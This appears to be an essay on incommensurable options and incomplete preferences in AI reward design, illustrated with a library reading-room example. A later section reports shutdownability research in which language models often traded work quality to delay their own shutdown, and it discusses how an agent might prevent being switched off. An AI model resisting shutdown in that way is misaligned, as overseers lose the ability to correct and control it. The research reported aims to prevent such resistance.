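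Abel and colleagues illustrate the gap with happiness and justice, and with a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. They also quote Chang's remark that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball except in some respect, such as mass or length. That remark doesn't give them enough support, because the trustees supplied a respect when they agreed to compare the rooms as reading rooms for this library, and the rooms may still be incommensurable. Happiness and justice are also values, whereas completeness is about outcomes. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, distinguishes the two with a fruit example. Apples and oranges differ in kind, but a shopper may still be exactly indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges.

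The theorem doesn't depend on these examples. Abel and colleagues draw from it the modest conclusion that designers should know what they give up when they write down a reward, and should be open to other ways of describing goals.

### Weighted sums and Pareto fronts

Engineers often know that their objectives conflict. According to Wang, a self-driving car's planner usually handles this by adding up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, then choosing the trajectory with the best total. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios. The total ranks every pair of trajectories, even though nobody claims that the tuned weights are a defensible ethical judgement about risk.

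The main alternative is Pareto optimisation, which discards any option that another option beats on one objective without doing worse on any other. The remaining options form the Pareto front. In Wang's example from transplant medicine, Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of rules for distributing donated livers and recorded deaths, regional differences in access, and transport distances. They identified the rules on the front and let policymakers choose among them.

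This looks like a method that respects incommensurability, but Wang argues that it can't detect it. Two options can both be on the front when one is obviously better, as with preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. They can also both be there when they are equally good, like the shopper's two bundles of fruit. The reading rooms give the same result:

| Rooms compared | Permissible weights on character | How the rooms compare | Does either beat the other on both values? |
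|---|---|---|---|
| E and R | 0.4 to 0.6 | Unranked | No |
| E and R | 4/9 only | Equally good | No |
| E and a room rated 9.5 for character and 1 for usefulness | 0.4 to 0.6 | E is better | No |

The Pareto front does not depend on which weights are reasonable. It in effect allows every weight from 0 to 1, so it leaves far too many pairs unranked. A weighted sum allows only one weight and therefore ranks every pair. Wang concludes that AI agents designed as optimisers cannot identify hard choices, and calls this the Identification Problem. The table suggests a narrower diagnosis, that neither method includes the range of reasonable weights. Wang's tentative remedy, using several reward models with different weights, would supply that range.

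A system that knows which options are unranked still has to act. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that it must use a hidden weighting, pick arbitrarily, or ask a human every time, and that a system that picks arbitrarily can no longer be called aligned with human values. This last claim seems too strong. If Sen and Raz are right that people may choose any option that isn't worse than another, a system that picks R at random does only what the trustees could properly do themselves. The danger is that a system that chose afresh at each offer could swap E for R and later swap R for the worn version of E.

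Wang grants that people have long used ordinary software with the same limitation, mostly without complaint, so differing from human choosers is not in itself an objection to AI. The difference matters more when a system makes many kinds of decision with little supervision. Suppose every expert in ethics agreed, with complete certainty, that several weightings of fairness and efficiency are permissible. A system with one fixed weighting would still differ from all of them on which choices are hard.

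### What a reward model learns from choices

Developers of language models rarely write the weights themselves. They show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model to give higher numbers to the answers that people choose. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the usual assumption, known as Boltzmann rationality, on which people choose better options more often but not always. For the two rooms, it gives

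P(R chosen over E) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U(R) − U(E)))),

where a larger β means less random choice.

Suppose a thousand people choose between E and R, and their weights on character are spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6. About 22 per cent will choose R. With β set to 1, the formula fits these choices if U(E) is about 1.25 higher than U(R). The same gap would fit equally well if everyone thought E slightly better but some chose carelessly, or if one weight were correct and people were guessing at it. In all three cases, the reward model records the same gap and ranks E above R.

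If the architect then raises R's usefulness to 10, half of the people choose R and the scores tie. Also raising its character from 4 to 4.1 gives it about 52 per cent of the choices and a higher reward than E. The reward model reduces a range of reasonable weights to a majority vote, so a system that maximised this reward would demolish the old room, even though E still leads by 7.40 to 6.46 for anyone who gives character a weight of 0.6.

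Wang makes the same point about one person who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday. She may prefer Lisbon, she may have found the cities incommensurable and picked one arbitrarily, or she may have started without a preference and formed one by deliberating. Her choice alone doesn't reveal which. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) attributes this ambiguity to data collection methods, because researchers generally require people to state a preference and don't let them answer that the options are incomparable.

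The obvious remedy is to let respondents say that two options cannot be ranked. Wang doubts that this would work, because respondents would have to tell incommensurability apart from indifference and uncertainty, which takes conceptual training. Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment gives some reason to be more hopeful, since their untrained subjects could apparently tell incommensurability from indifference. Telling it from uncertainty is harder. Even with perfect answers, a single reward cannot represent "neither better, worse nor equal". The closest it can come is to give both options the same number, but then a small improvement to one would make it score higher than the other, even though the two might still be impossible to rank.

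### A charge for replacing what exists

A defender of scalar objectives can reply that a reward can depend on the existing room and what the system does to it, as well as on which room the library ends up with. Suppose the system gives character a weight of 0.4 and subtracts 1 point for replacing E. It will then accept a new room only if that room scores more than 1 point higher than E. This is Cohen's bias in the form that Bader gave it, with the existing room's extra value set at 1.

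| Offer | Character | Usefulness | Gain over E | Gain after the charge | System with the charge | Status quo maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 4 | 9 | 0.4 | −0.6 | Refuses | Refuses |
| The grander design | 6 | 10 | 1.8 | 0.8 | Accepts | Accepts |
| A better panelled room | 9.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Refuses | Accepts |
| A bright modern room | 5 | 10 | 1.4 | 0.4 | Accepts | Refuses |

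On the first two offers, this system makes the same choices as a trustee who keeps what she has unless the alternative is better, but it differs from her on the other two. The better panelled room beats E on both values, so no reasonable weighting favours E, but the system turns the room down because the gain is too small. The bright modern room and E cannot be ranked, and E leads by 7.4 to 7.0 when character has a weight of 0.6. The system still accepts the modern room because the gain is large at the one weight it uses.

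Adjusting the figures won't remove both errors. If a room's two ratings are each higher than E's by the same small amount, its score is higher by that amount at every weight, so any positive charge will block some improvements that everyone should accept. With no charge, using any single weight will mean accepting some unranked offers. For example, a room rated 10 for character and 4.1 for usefulness scores higher than E at a weight of 0.5 and would be accepted, but it scores lower than E at a weight of 0.4.

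A better formula scores each new room by its smallest lead over E across all permissible weights, and scores keeping E as zero. R then gets −1.4, the grander design 0.2, the better panelled room 0.5 and the bright modern room −0.4. The system accepts only the two rooms with positive scores, and on any single offer it does what status quo maintenance requires.

These numbers don't measure how good the rooms are, however. Moving to R when the library has E scores −1.4, and moving to E when it has R scores −0.4. No fixed pair of scores for the two rooms could make both exchanges a loss. The designer also had to supply the range of weights before the formula could produce any scores. Even then, the formula still ranks options that the trustees regard as on a par. The rival architect's room, rated 8 and 7.5, gets 0.4 and so beats the grander design, which gets 0.2.

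### Scores for whole histories

The defender can go further and score entire histories, meaning everything that happens and that the system does from start to finish. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that these utility functions can express preferences that extend over time, such as wanting to keep a promise, which a reward for the current situation can't easily capture. A designer could give 1 to every history in which the library follows status quo maintenance and 0 to all the others. A system that maximised this score would follow the rule through any series of offers.

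The same construction works for any rule a system can follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that if someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, one can always "explain" the purchases with a function that gives a utility of one to exactly that sequence. They see this as a flaw in such functions, because we then can't use behaviour to distinguish a sensible explanation from a degenerate one. Many functions over histories are also too complex to compute.

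So a system with a single numerical objective can refuse R. The rest of the objection concerns what the number means. The architect argued that R scores higher than E and is therefore better. But whether a library started with E or R, the history that keeps the original room scores 1 and the history that builds the other room scores 0. The rooms and the readers are the same in both libraries, so these scores don't show which room is better.

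The function gives every rule-following history a score of 1, so it treats them as equal rather than incommensurable. A bonus of a thousandth of a point for extra sockets would break the tie. The function reproduces the trustee's behaviour without representing her reason for it, and whoever wrote it had to know beforehand which refusals were right. The original objection therefore still applies to the compact scores that engineers mostly use, which assign each outcome a number and treat the higher number as better.

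### Do language models have complete preferences?

Nobody writes down a utility function for a language model, so researchers have to test whether its choices fit one. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact. They showed a model two outcomes and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They then repeated the question with the order reversed and used the answers to estimate how often the model preferred each outcome.

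They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats each outcome's utility as a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The probability that a language model prefers x to y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fit improved as models became larger. Preference cycles became rarer too, and fell below 1 per cent of sampled triples in the largest models. As a proxy for completeness, Mazeika and colleagues used the average confidence of a model's choices, which also rose with scale.

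A model's confidence is weak evidence that it ranks one outcome above another, because the only permitted answers were "A" and "B" and it had no direct way to report that it couldn't rank them. A trustee who secretly adopts a weight of 0.42 would also answer every question decisively, but her answers wouldn't show that she thinks one room better.

Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between a car and different sums of money. It always took the money at $10,000 and always took the car at $1,000, but at $3,000 it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. They interpret the constant "A" as indifference, and they found that counting such answers as a 50–50 split made the utility models fit much better across many language models.

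But incommensurability would produce the same three results, since large changes can also settle a comparison between incommensurable options. An offer of $3,100 would help distinguish indifference from incommensurability, because if GPT-4o were indifferent between $3,000 and the car, another hundred dollars should make it take the money.

A good fit doesn't rule out gaps in the ranking either, because Thurstonian utilities can reproduce the choices that gaps lead to. If the car has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, while $3,000 and $4,000 have means of 0 and 1 and standard deviations of 0.1, the formula predicts that a model will almost always choose $4,000 over $3,000 but will choose it over the car only 54 per cent of the time. This is the small-improvement pattern, and it would appear in the fitted utilities as an unusually wide bell curve for the car.

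### Replications and critiques from 2026

The basic result has held up on newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven of them, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, on outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices the researchers had held back, and at least 88.9 per cent for every combination of model and subject. But the paper's main finding is a gap between these utilities and how the models behave.

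Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) doubt that a language model's choices come from a single ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, they asked seven open-weight models which of two jokes was funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which of two cities was larger, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. If a model has one ranking and adds the same kind of random noise to every option, its choices should obey strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if it chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices.

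The small-improvement pattern violates this condition, since $4,000 is always chosen over $3,000 but is chosen over the car hardly more often than $3,000 is. Chawla and colleagues found significant violations for every model and subject, even with the wording and order of the question held fixed. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of several rankings, each internally consistent, often predicted choices better than a single ranking did.

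Hájek and Rabinowicz also use a set of rankings to represent parity, but needing several rankings to account for these models' answers does not establish that the models find some options on a par. On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ran from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. It was also 4.9 for OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations, although one of any two cities is larger unless they tie. The mixture of rankings for cities must therefore come from ignorance or inconsistency, and the mixture for moral dilemmas could have the same source.

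Averaging can also create a ranking that was not there before. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave models pairwise trade-offs between violations of moral values, in several sets of short scenarios, and found weak or unstable orderings in most sets. Pooling a model's responses produced a transitive ordering that matched none of the individual sets. A clear overall ranking is therefore poor evidence that a model weighs values consistently.

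Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, come closest to a small-improvement test. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared each version with the same 30 statements, 20 times each. As an outcome becomes more desirable, a coherent model should never become less likely to choose it.

On average, only 59.5 per cent of the resulting seven-step series passed, across 16 model configurations. Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on did best, at 80.1 per cent. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time, so they could tell which was which. Size didn't reliably help:

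| Model | Series passed without reasoning | Series passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, since a dip from 50 to 48 per cent counts as a failure, and most series rose overall. Still, Ajayi and colleagues have good reason to doubt that coherence simply grows with scale.

Their test, however, detects incoherence, not incompleteness. A model that found an outcome and a comparison statement incommensurable might choose each about half the time no matter how much the outcome improved, and it would still pass. The choice rate could also stay flat because the model has a firm preference that no improvement on offer can overturn, like that of Chang's friend, who turns down any sum of money. A firm preference better explains these results, because most choices were close to unanimous.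 To look for incommensurability, one would have to start with pairs in which a model chooses each option about equally often, improve one option slightly, and see whether the model chooses it much more often.

### Letting models decline to rank

Some researchers offer models more than two answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) added "Equal" and "Depends" to a set of moral dilemmas, reported how often models used them, and left those answers out when building rankings. In *Are We Aligned?* (2025), phi-4 and Google's Gemini Flash models expressed no clear preference in more than half of their responses to conflicts between fairness and privacy. So some models decline to rank options when allowed to, but "no clear preference" covers indifference as well as incommensurability.

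When someone else's stated preferences are incomplete, models tend to assume the rest. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OSS-120B a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person preferred. Often the ranking didn't determine the answer. For instance, a reader who ranks panelling above sockets and sockets above lamps might prefer either panelling alone or sockets and lamps together.

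All four models nearly always answered such questions by comparing the best item in each bundle, even when one bundle held a single item and the other held twenty. They seldom mentioned that this was an assumption. Letting them write code made no difference, because they wrote the assumption into the program. Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped on some tasks, but on another it led Claude to choose that option when the question could be answered. The reader may have a definite preference that she hasn't stated, so these are failures to notice missing information. An assistant that makes them would be just as likely to miss that she has no preference.

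Wang doubts that any study of choices could settle the matter. On this view, incommensurability depends on conceptual and normative reflection about the options, and behaviour alone can't clearly distinguish it from equality or uncertainty. A model's probabilities can't either, since an even split between two answers might reflect any of the three. Wang also questions whether a language model that recommends Lisbon is choosing, because good weather and low prices are not its objectives.

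The doubt about equality seems overstated. Wang uses the small-improvement test to define the difference, and an experimenter can apply that test to choices, as Cettolin and Riedl did with their urns. The doubt about uncertainty is harder to answer, because a slight improvement to one option might also make no difference to a model that did not know which was better. Complete choices would not prove that the options can be ranked either, since a model that always chose R over E might only have acquired a fixed weight in training. The trustee could still deny that R is the better room.

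## AI designs that leave some options unranked

Wang proposes giving a system several largely similar reward models instead of one, each weighting the objectives slightly differently. The system prefers one option to another only if every model gives it a higher score. If every model gives both options the same score, the system is indifferent between them, and if the models' rankings differ, it treats the choice as hard. Wang took the idea from Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compared a person's permissible orderings to the members of a jury.

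Suppose the library's system has three models, with weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on character.

| Room | Weight of 0.4 | Weight of 0.5 | Weight of 0.6 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E (existing) | 6.6 | 7.0 | 7.4 | |
| R | 7.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 | The models disagree |
| R with extra sockets | 7.06 | 6.55 | 6.04 | The models disagree |
| The grander design | 8.4 | 8.0 | 7.6 | Better than E |

All three models score R higher with the extra sockets, but the sockets don't change any model's verdict on E. This is the small-improvement pattern, which a single score for each room cannot reproduce.

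Wang's paper reports no test of the idea, and Wang expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single reward model. For two values, two models would be enough, one at each end of the range of weightings. More values would mean more extreme weightings to cover, which would raise the cost.

The models' disagreement also doesn't prove that the rooms are incommensurable. Engineers already use robust optimisation to find choices that work well across a range of possible weights. Wang says that this method assumes one weighting is correct, whereas the ensemble assumes that there is no single correct one. But the same three models could represent three permissible weights or three guesses at the right one. Their scores would be identical either way, so the designer has to know which they represent. If they are guesses, a survey of readers might identify the right weighting.

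When the models disagree, the system still needs a rule for choosing. It could keep whichever room already exists, or pick at random and record its choices so that it never traded down to the worn version of E. It could also ask the trustees, but they would face the same choice they started with.

### Stopping to ask

In a 2024 chapter called *Human in the Loop!*, which Wang discusses, Chang argues that if machines are to share our values and make choices for us, they should face hard choices too. When a machine faces one, it should "halt its processing and await human input". This fits her view that people can create reasons by committing themselves to one of two options on a par. If the trustees committed themselves to the panelling after the system had stopped, they would have a reason to keep E that did not exist when the system made its calculations.

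A system of this kind would favour the existing room, E, by leaving it in place until the trustees replied. That does no harm if nothing is urgent, but if damp were rotting the panelling, the delay could make the room impossible to keep.

The main drawback is the number of questions the system has to ask. With permissible weights from 0.4 to 0.6, it would ask about an offer that gave up one point of character only if the offer added between about 0.67 and 1.5 points of usefulness. With weights from 0.3 to 0.7, it would ask if the gain was between about 0.43 and 2.33 points. The more weightings a designer recognises as reasonable, the more often the system will have to interrupt the trustees.

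Wang objects that many systems have no time to ask a person. A self-driving car could face many hard choices on one journey, and handing each one to the driver would be dangerous. It would also defeat the car's purpose, since people often build such systems to avoid making the decisions themselves. Wang also thinks Chang needs to explain why machines must recognise hard choices at all.

The objection about speed is weak for a library that replaces its reading room once a century, and Wang agrees that slow, infrequent decisions are the best place to address the problem. But Chang's proposal works only if the system can recognise which choices are hard, so it would need something like the ensemble.

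### Wang's resolution problem

A system might have to settle a hard choice itself if nobody is available to answer. Wang argues that current systems cannot, and calls this the Resolution Problem. For Wang, resolving a hard choice means coming to prefer one option through deliberation, without learning anything new about either. Wang's example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. If he had come to prefer fighting after thinking it through, he would have changed as a person, whereas a coin toss would only have determined what he did.

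Some programs can already modify their own reward models to a limited extent. But according to Wang, they do so within learning procedures that people designed for their own purposes, which is very different from how people reconsider their ends.

It is also unclear whether anyone should want a system that can revise its own weights. Suppose the library's system narrowed its range of weights from 0.4–0.6 to 0.5–0.6. E would then be better than R on every remaining weight. But the narrower range would also apply to later decisions, and the trustees never agreed to it. Wang worries that systems that revise their objectives could drift away from human goals and become harder to interpret. Wang adds that people may want to make some trade-offs themselves.

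The argument for AI systems that resolve hard choices instead of picking at random concerns accountability. Picking at random breaks the causal link between a system's internal states and its choice, so Wang thinks AI systems will have to resolve hard choices if people ever hold them accountable for those choices. Wang calls this a big "if" and does not reach a verdict. Either way, the trustees don't need such a system. If they may properly choose either room, a random pick is acceptable, and if they want to commit themselves to one, they can do it on their own.

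### Training systems not to care when they shut down

Researchers have already trained systems to have incomplete preferences, though for a different purpose. They worry that a capable system would resist being switched off because it could achieve more by staying on. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes to prevent this with a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is, roughly, the system's whole history up to shutdown. Under POST, the system can prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, but it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, such a system maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

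Suppose a system of this kind manages the library, and the trustees will switch it off after either one year or two. It would not spend part of the building budget on delaying its shutdown, because the library would then get a worse room whether the system ran for one year or two. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that this removes one source of resistance to shutdown, the attempt to run longer for the sake of future gains.

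POST does not make the system refuse R, however. If the shutdown time is the same whichever room the library has, the system compares trajectories of equal length, and its preferences between those may be complete. A designer could try to put the gap between panelled and modern rooms instead, so that the system had preferences within each kind but not between them. But then no improvement, however large, would make the system prefer a room of one kind to a room of the other. It would not prefer the grander design to E, or E to even the worst modern room.

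It would not reliably keep E in any case, because in this research a system lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* comes closer to the trustees' situation, because its model of shutdown includes an explicit status quo. Each act in that model combines a decision about shutdown with some other option, and the system's preferences over either part should not depend on the other.

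The training method for POST rewards variety. An agent meets the same situation many times without being able to tell the occasions apart, and it earns less for repeatedly choosing the same length. Since it can't keep track of its earlier choices, it does best by choosing a length at random and then performing the task as well as it can. Researchers measure how evenly it spreads its choices by

neutrality = −Σ p(l) log₂ p(l),

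where p(l) is the probability that it chooses length l. With two lengths, the result is 1 if it chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

Thornley and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, first tried the method on simple agents that moved around a grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended it to neural networks and language models. Their grid agents collected coins and could press a button to delay shutdown. On new grids, agents trained for neutrality scored about 0.75 and 0.77 on the measure, depending on the learning algorithm, while agents trained with a conventional reward scored 0. The neutral agents also collected 11 and 17 per cent more of the value available at the lengths they chose than the conventional agents did.

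The language models answered questions about when to shut down. In one example, a model could shut down after 50,000 timesteps and deliver an analysis that scored 5 or 3, or after 100,000 and deliver one that scored 9 or 7. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* now reports new results from October 2026, because the order of the options had partly determined the earlier ones. After training, the four models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality on new tasks, where perfectly even choices would score about 0.90. They almost never chose the lower-scoring work for a given shutdown time. Mere indifference would be a poor explanation for the neutrality, because a change in the scores would break a tie, but the models continued to choose both shutdown times across questions with different scores.

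In a harder test, the models could influence when they were shut down, but only by accepting lower scores for their work. In one question, a model had a 65 per cent chance of an early shutdown, with work that scored 3, and a 35 per cent chance of a late one, with work that scored 9. By spending time on a script, it could raise the chance of a late shutdown to 75 per cent, but its work would score two points less in either case. The expected score would rise from 5.1 to 5.5. A neutral system should decline, because the script lowers its score whether shutdown comes early or late. The table shows how often the models made this kind of trade, including on a follow-up test where it raised the expected score only slightly.

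| Model | Paid, conventional training | Paid, neutrality training | Paid for a small gain, conventional training | Paid for a small gain, neutrality training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

The training helped every model, but all of them still paid in about two-thirds or more of their answers on the main test. Random noise is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because it would pull the rates towards 50 per cent, and two models fell below that on the follow-up test. The experiments so far show that training can produce gaps in a model's choices, but that these carry over only partly to a new kind of decision. Cullen and colleagues plan to try more complex agents and environments.

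### Penalties for closing off possibilities

An older approach keeps a single numerical objective and subtracts a penalty for changing the world too much. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced one version in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). The designer gives the system some auxiliary goals, which may be random, and penalises any action that changes how well the system could achieve them. In simplified form, the system maximises

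reward − λ × (average change in attainable value, compared with doing nothing),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty, and gains and losses in attainable value both count as changes. After tests on small grids, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied the method later in 2020 to larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life. With a single random auxiliary goal, their agent completed its task and avoided many side effects, at a modest cost in performance.

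Suppose the library's system gives character a weight of 0.4 and has two auxiliary goals, maximizing character and maximizing usefulness. The architect can build his design at any time, but nobody can restore the old panelling once it is removed. If the system builds R, the highest attainable character drops from 9 to 4. The highest attainable usefulness remains 9, since the system could have built R later. The average change across the two goals is therefore 2.5.

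| Offer | Gain over E | Average change | Choice if λ = 1 | Choice if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.4 | 2.5 | Refuses | Refuses |
| The grander design | 1.8 | 1.5 | Accepts | Refuses |
| R, if builders could restore E exactly | 0.4 | 0 | Accepts | Accepts |

With the stronger penalty, the system refuses the grander design, even though it is better than E on every reasonable weighting. If builders could restore E, the system would build R, even though the two rooms would be as hard to rank as before. The penalty protects the ability to go back. Designers want this for safety, in case the reward they wrote leaves out something important, and their reason would be just as good if every pair of rooms had a ranking. A trustee could use it to argue for caution, but it would not support denying that R is better.

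### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should aim to follow standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate these standards. They think learning a reward from people's choices is suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values against each other.

Wang replies that the standards for a role can themselves produce hard choices. Some clearly do. If the library's system must both serve readers and look after historic interiors, it faces the same problem the trustees did. But a standard can also determine what the system should do without ranking the options, at least if the standard is specific enough. A rule against demolishing irreplaceable work without the trustees' consent would stop the system from building R, whichever room was better, though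 the trustees would still have to decide whether to consent.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also list ways to represent incomplete preferences directly, including utilities that are ranges or lists of numbers instead of a single number. A drawback of ranges is that they can overlap even when one room is plainly better, as the refurbishment of E illustrated.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take a related approach in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), calling for "thick" models of value that would distinguish people's lasting values from their passing preferences. These models would apply to institutions as well as AI systems. Such a model might record that the trustees value the panelling as a link with earlier scholars, and separate that from a fondness for dark wood. This would help the system understand character and usefulness better, but the trustees already understand both and still can't say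 which room is better.

### The pressure to complete preferences

Even if designers can build systems with gaps in their preferences, the gaps may not last. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that such a system could do better by its own standards by filling those gaps. They imagine two friends, John and David, who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. Both like pepperoni more than mushroom. John likes anchovy least of the three and David likes it most, so John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

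Before John and David know which offers will come, they could agree that John will stop vetoing the first swap and David will stop vetoing the second. They would then sometimes gain an anchovy pizza and sometimes give one up. If they let chance decide whether each promise took effect, they could choose the probabilities so that they ended up with anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often, and mushroom less often. Both would be better off on average.

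John and David follow the same rule as an ensemble that keeps what exists whenever its models disagree. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In the first, the library has the worn version of E and is offered R. In the second, it has R and is offered E in its original condition. The system has to choose a plan before it observes which case occurs.

| Plan | Room if it has the worn E | Room if it has R | Average score with 0.4 on character | Average score with 0.6 on character |
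|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the existing room | Worn E | R | 6.7 | 6.55 |
| Accept the offer | R | E | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Always end with R | R | R | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Always end with panelling | Worn E | E | 6.5 | 7.25 |

Keeping whatever the library has is the only plan with a lower average than another plan on every permissible weighting. Each of the other plans is what a system with a single fixed weight would choose, for example 0.46 for accepting the offer, 0.42 for R and 0.5 for the panelling. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable, because a system can gain by committing itself to more complete ones.

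One way to resist is to reject the comparison of averages. If the library has the worn room, R is not better, and if it has R, E is not better, so accepting the offer improves nothing in either case. The choice has the same form as Hare's coin-toss puzzle, and the principle that Bales and colleagues defend allows the system to keep the existing room. As in that puzzle, this answer is less convincing for a system that will face thousands of such offers.

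Wentworth and Lorell list weaknesses in their own argument. They assume that John and David ignore the future when swapping pizzas but consider it when making their agreement, and that both expect the same offers. If John and David expected different offers, they might find no probabilities that suited them both.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) accepts that a system should avoid plans worse than others available to it, but denies that this requires complete preferences. His rule has the system look ahead, discard such plans and choose freely among the rest. A system following this rule could pick any of the last three plans in the table. Petersen proves that the system never ends up with something worse than it could have had, provided it knows what choices lie ahead. He also shows that some choices between unranked options always remain open, even when unforeseen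 options appear.

A discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* includes an example that fits the reading rooms. The system may choose either E or R when the options are worn E, E and R. A system with complete preferences could also choose either one if it treated E and R as equally good, but adding a few sockets to one of them would break the tie.

Wentworth answered that this freedom comes too early to be useful, because once the system has chosen a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete, and its behavior is what matters for the shutdown problem. If it chose a plan in which nobody switches it off, it might actively prevent people from doing so. Petersen replied that his results covered only the planning rule, which he had not yet combined with the other requirements in Thornley's proposal.

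Another participant in the discussion described a system that can exchange A for B and then B for a slightly better version of A. The system must either pass up a guaranteed gain or deliberately exchange A for B, even though neither is ranked above the other. For the library, this might mean building R only because the architect would later exchange it for E with a better lamp. If the trustees care only about the final room, their system should accept R as an intermediate step, and R not being better than E is no longer enough reason to refuse it.

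Wentworth and Lorell point out that a designer or a training process could also fill the gaps in a system's preferences, even if the system never looked ahead. The shutdown experiments provide limited evidence of this. Conventional fine-tuning lowered the neutrality of all four language models, and Qwen3-14B's fell from 0.231 to 0.031. The reward was the task score, which was higher for the longer run in the published examples, so the models learned to choose one length almost every time. Similarly, if an engineer trained the library's system on average scores, it would probably learn to rank E and R even if the trustees never did.
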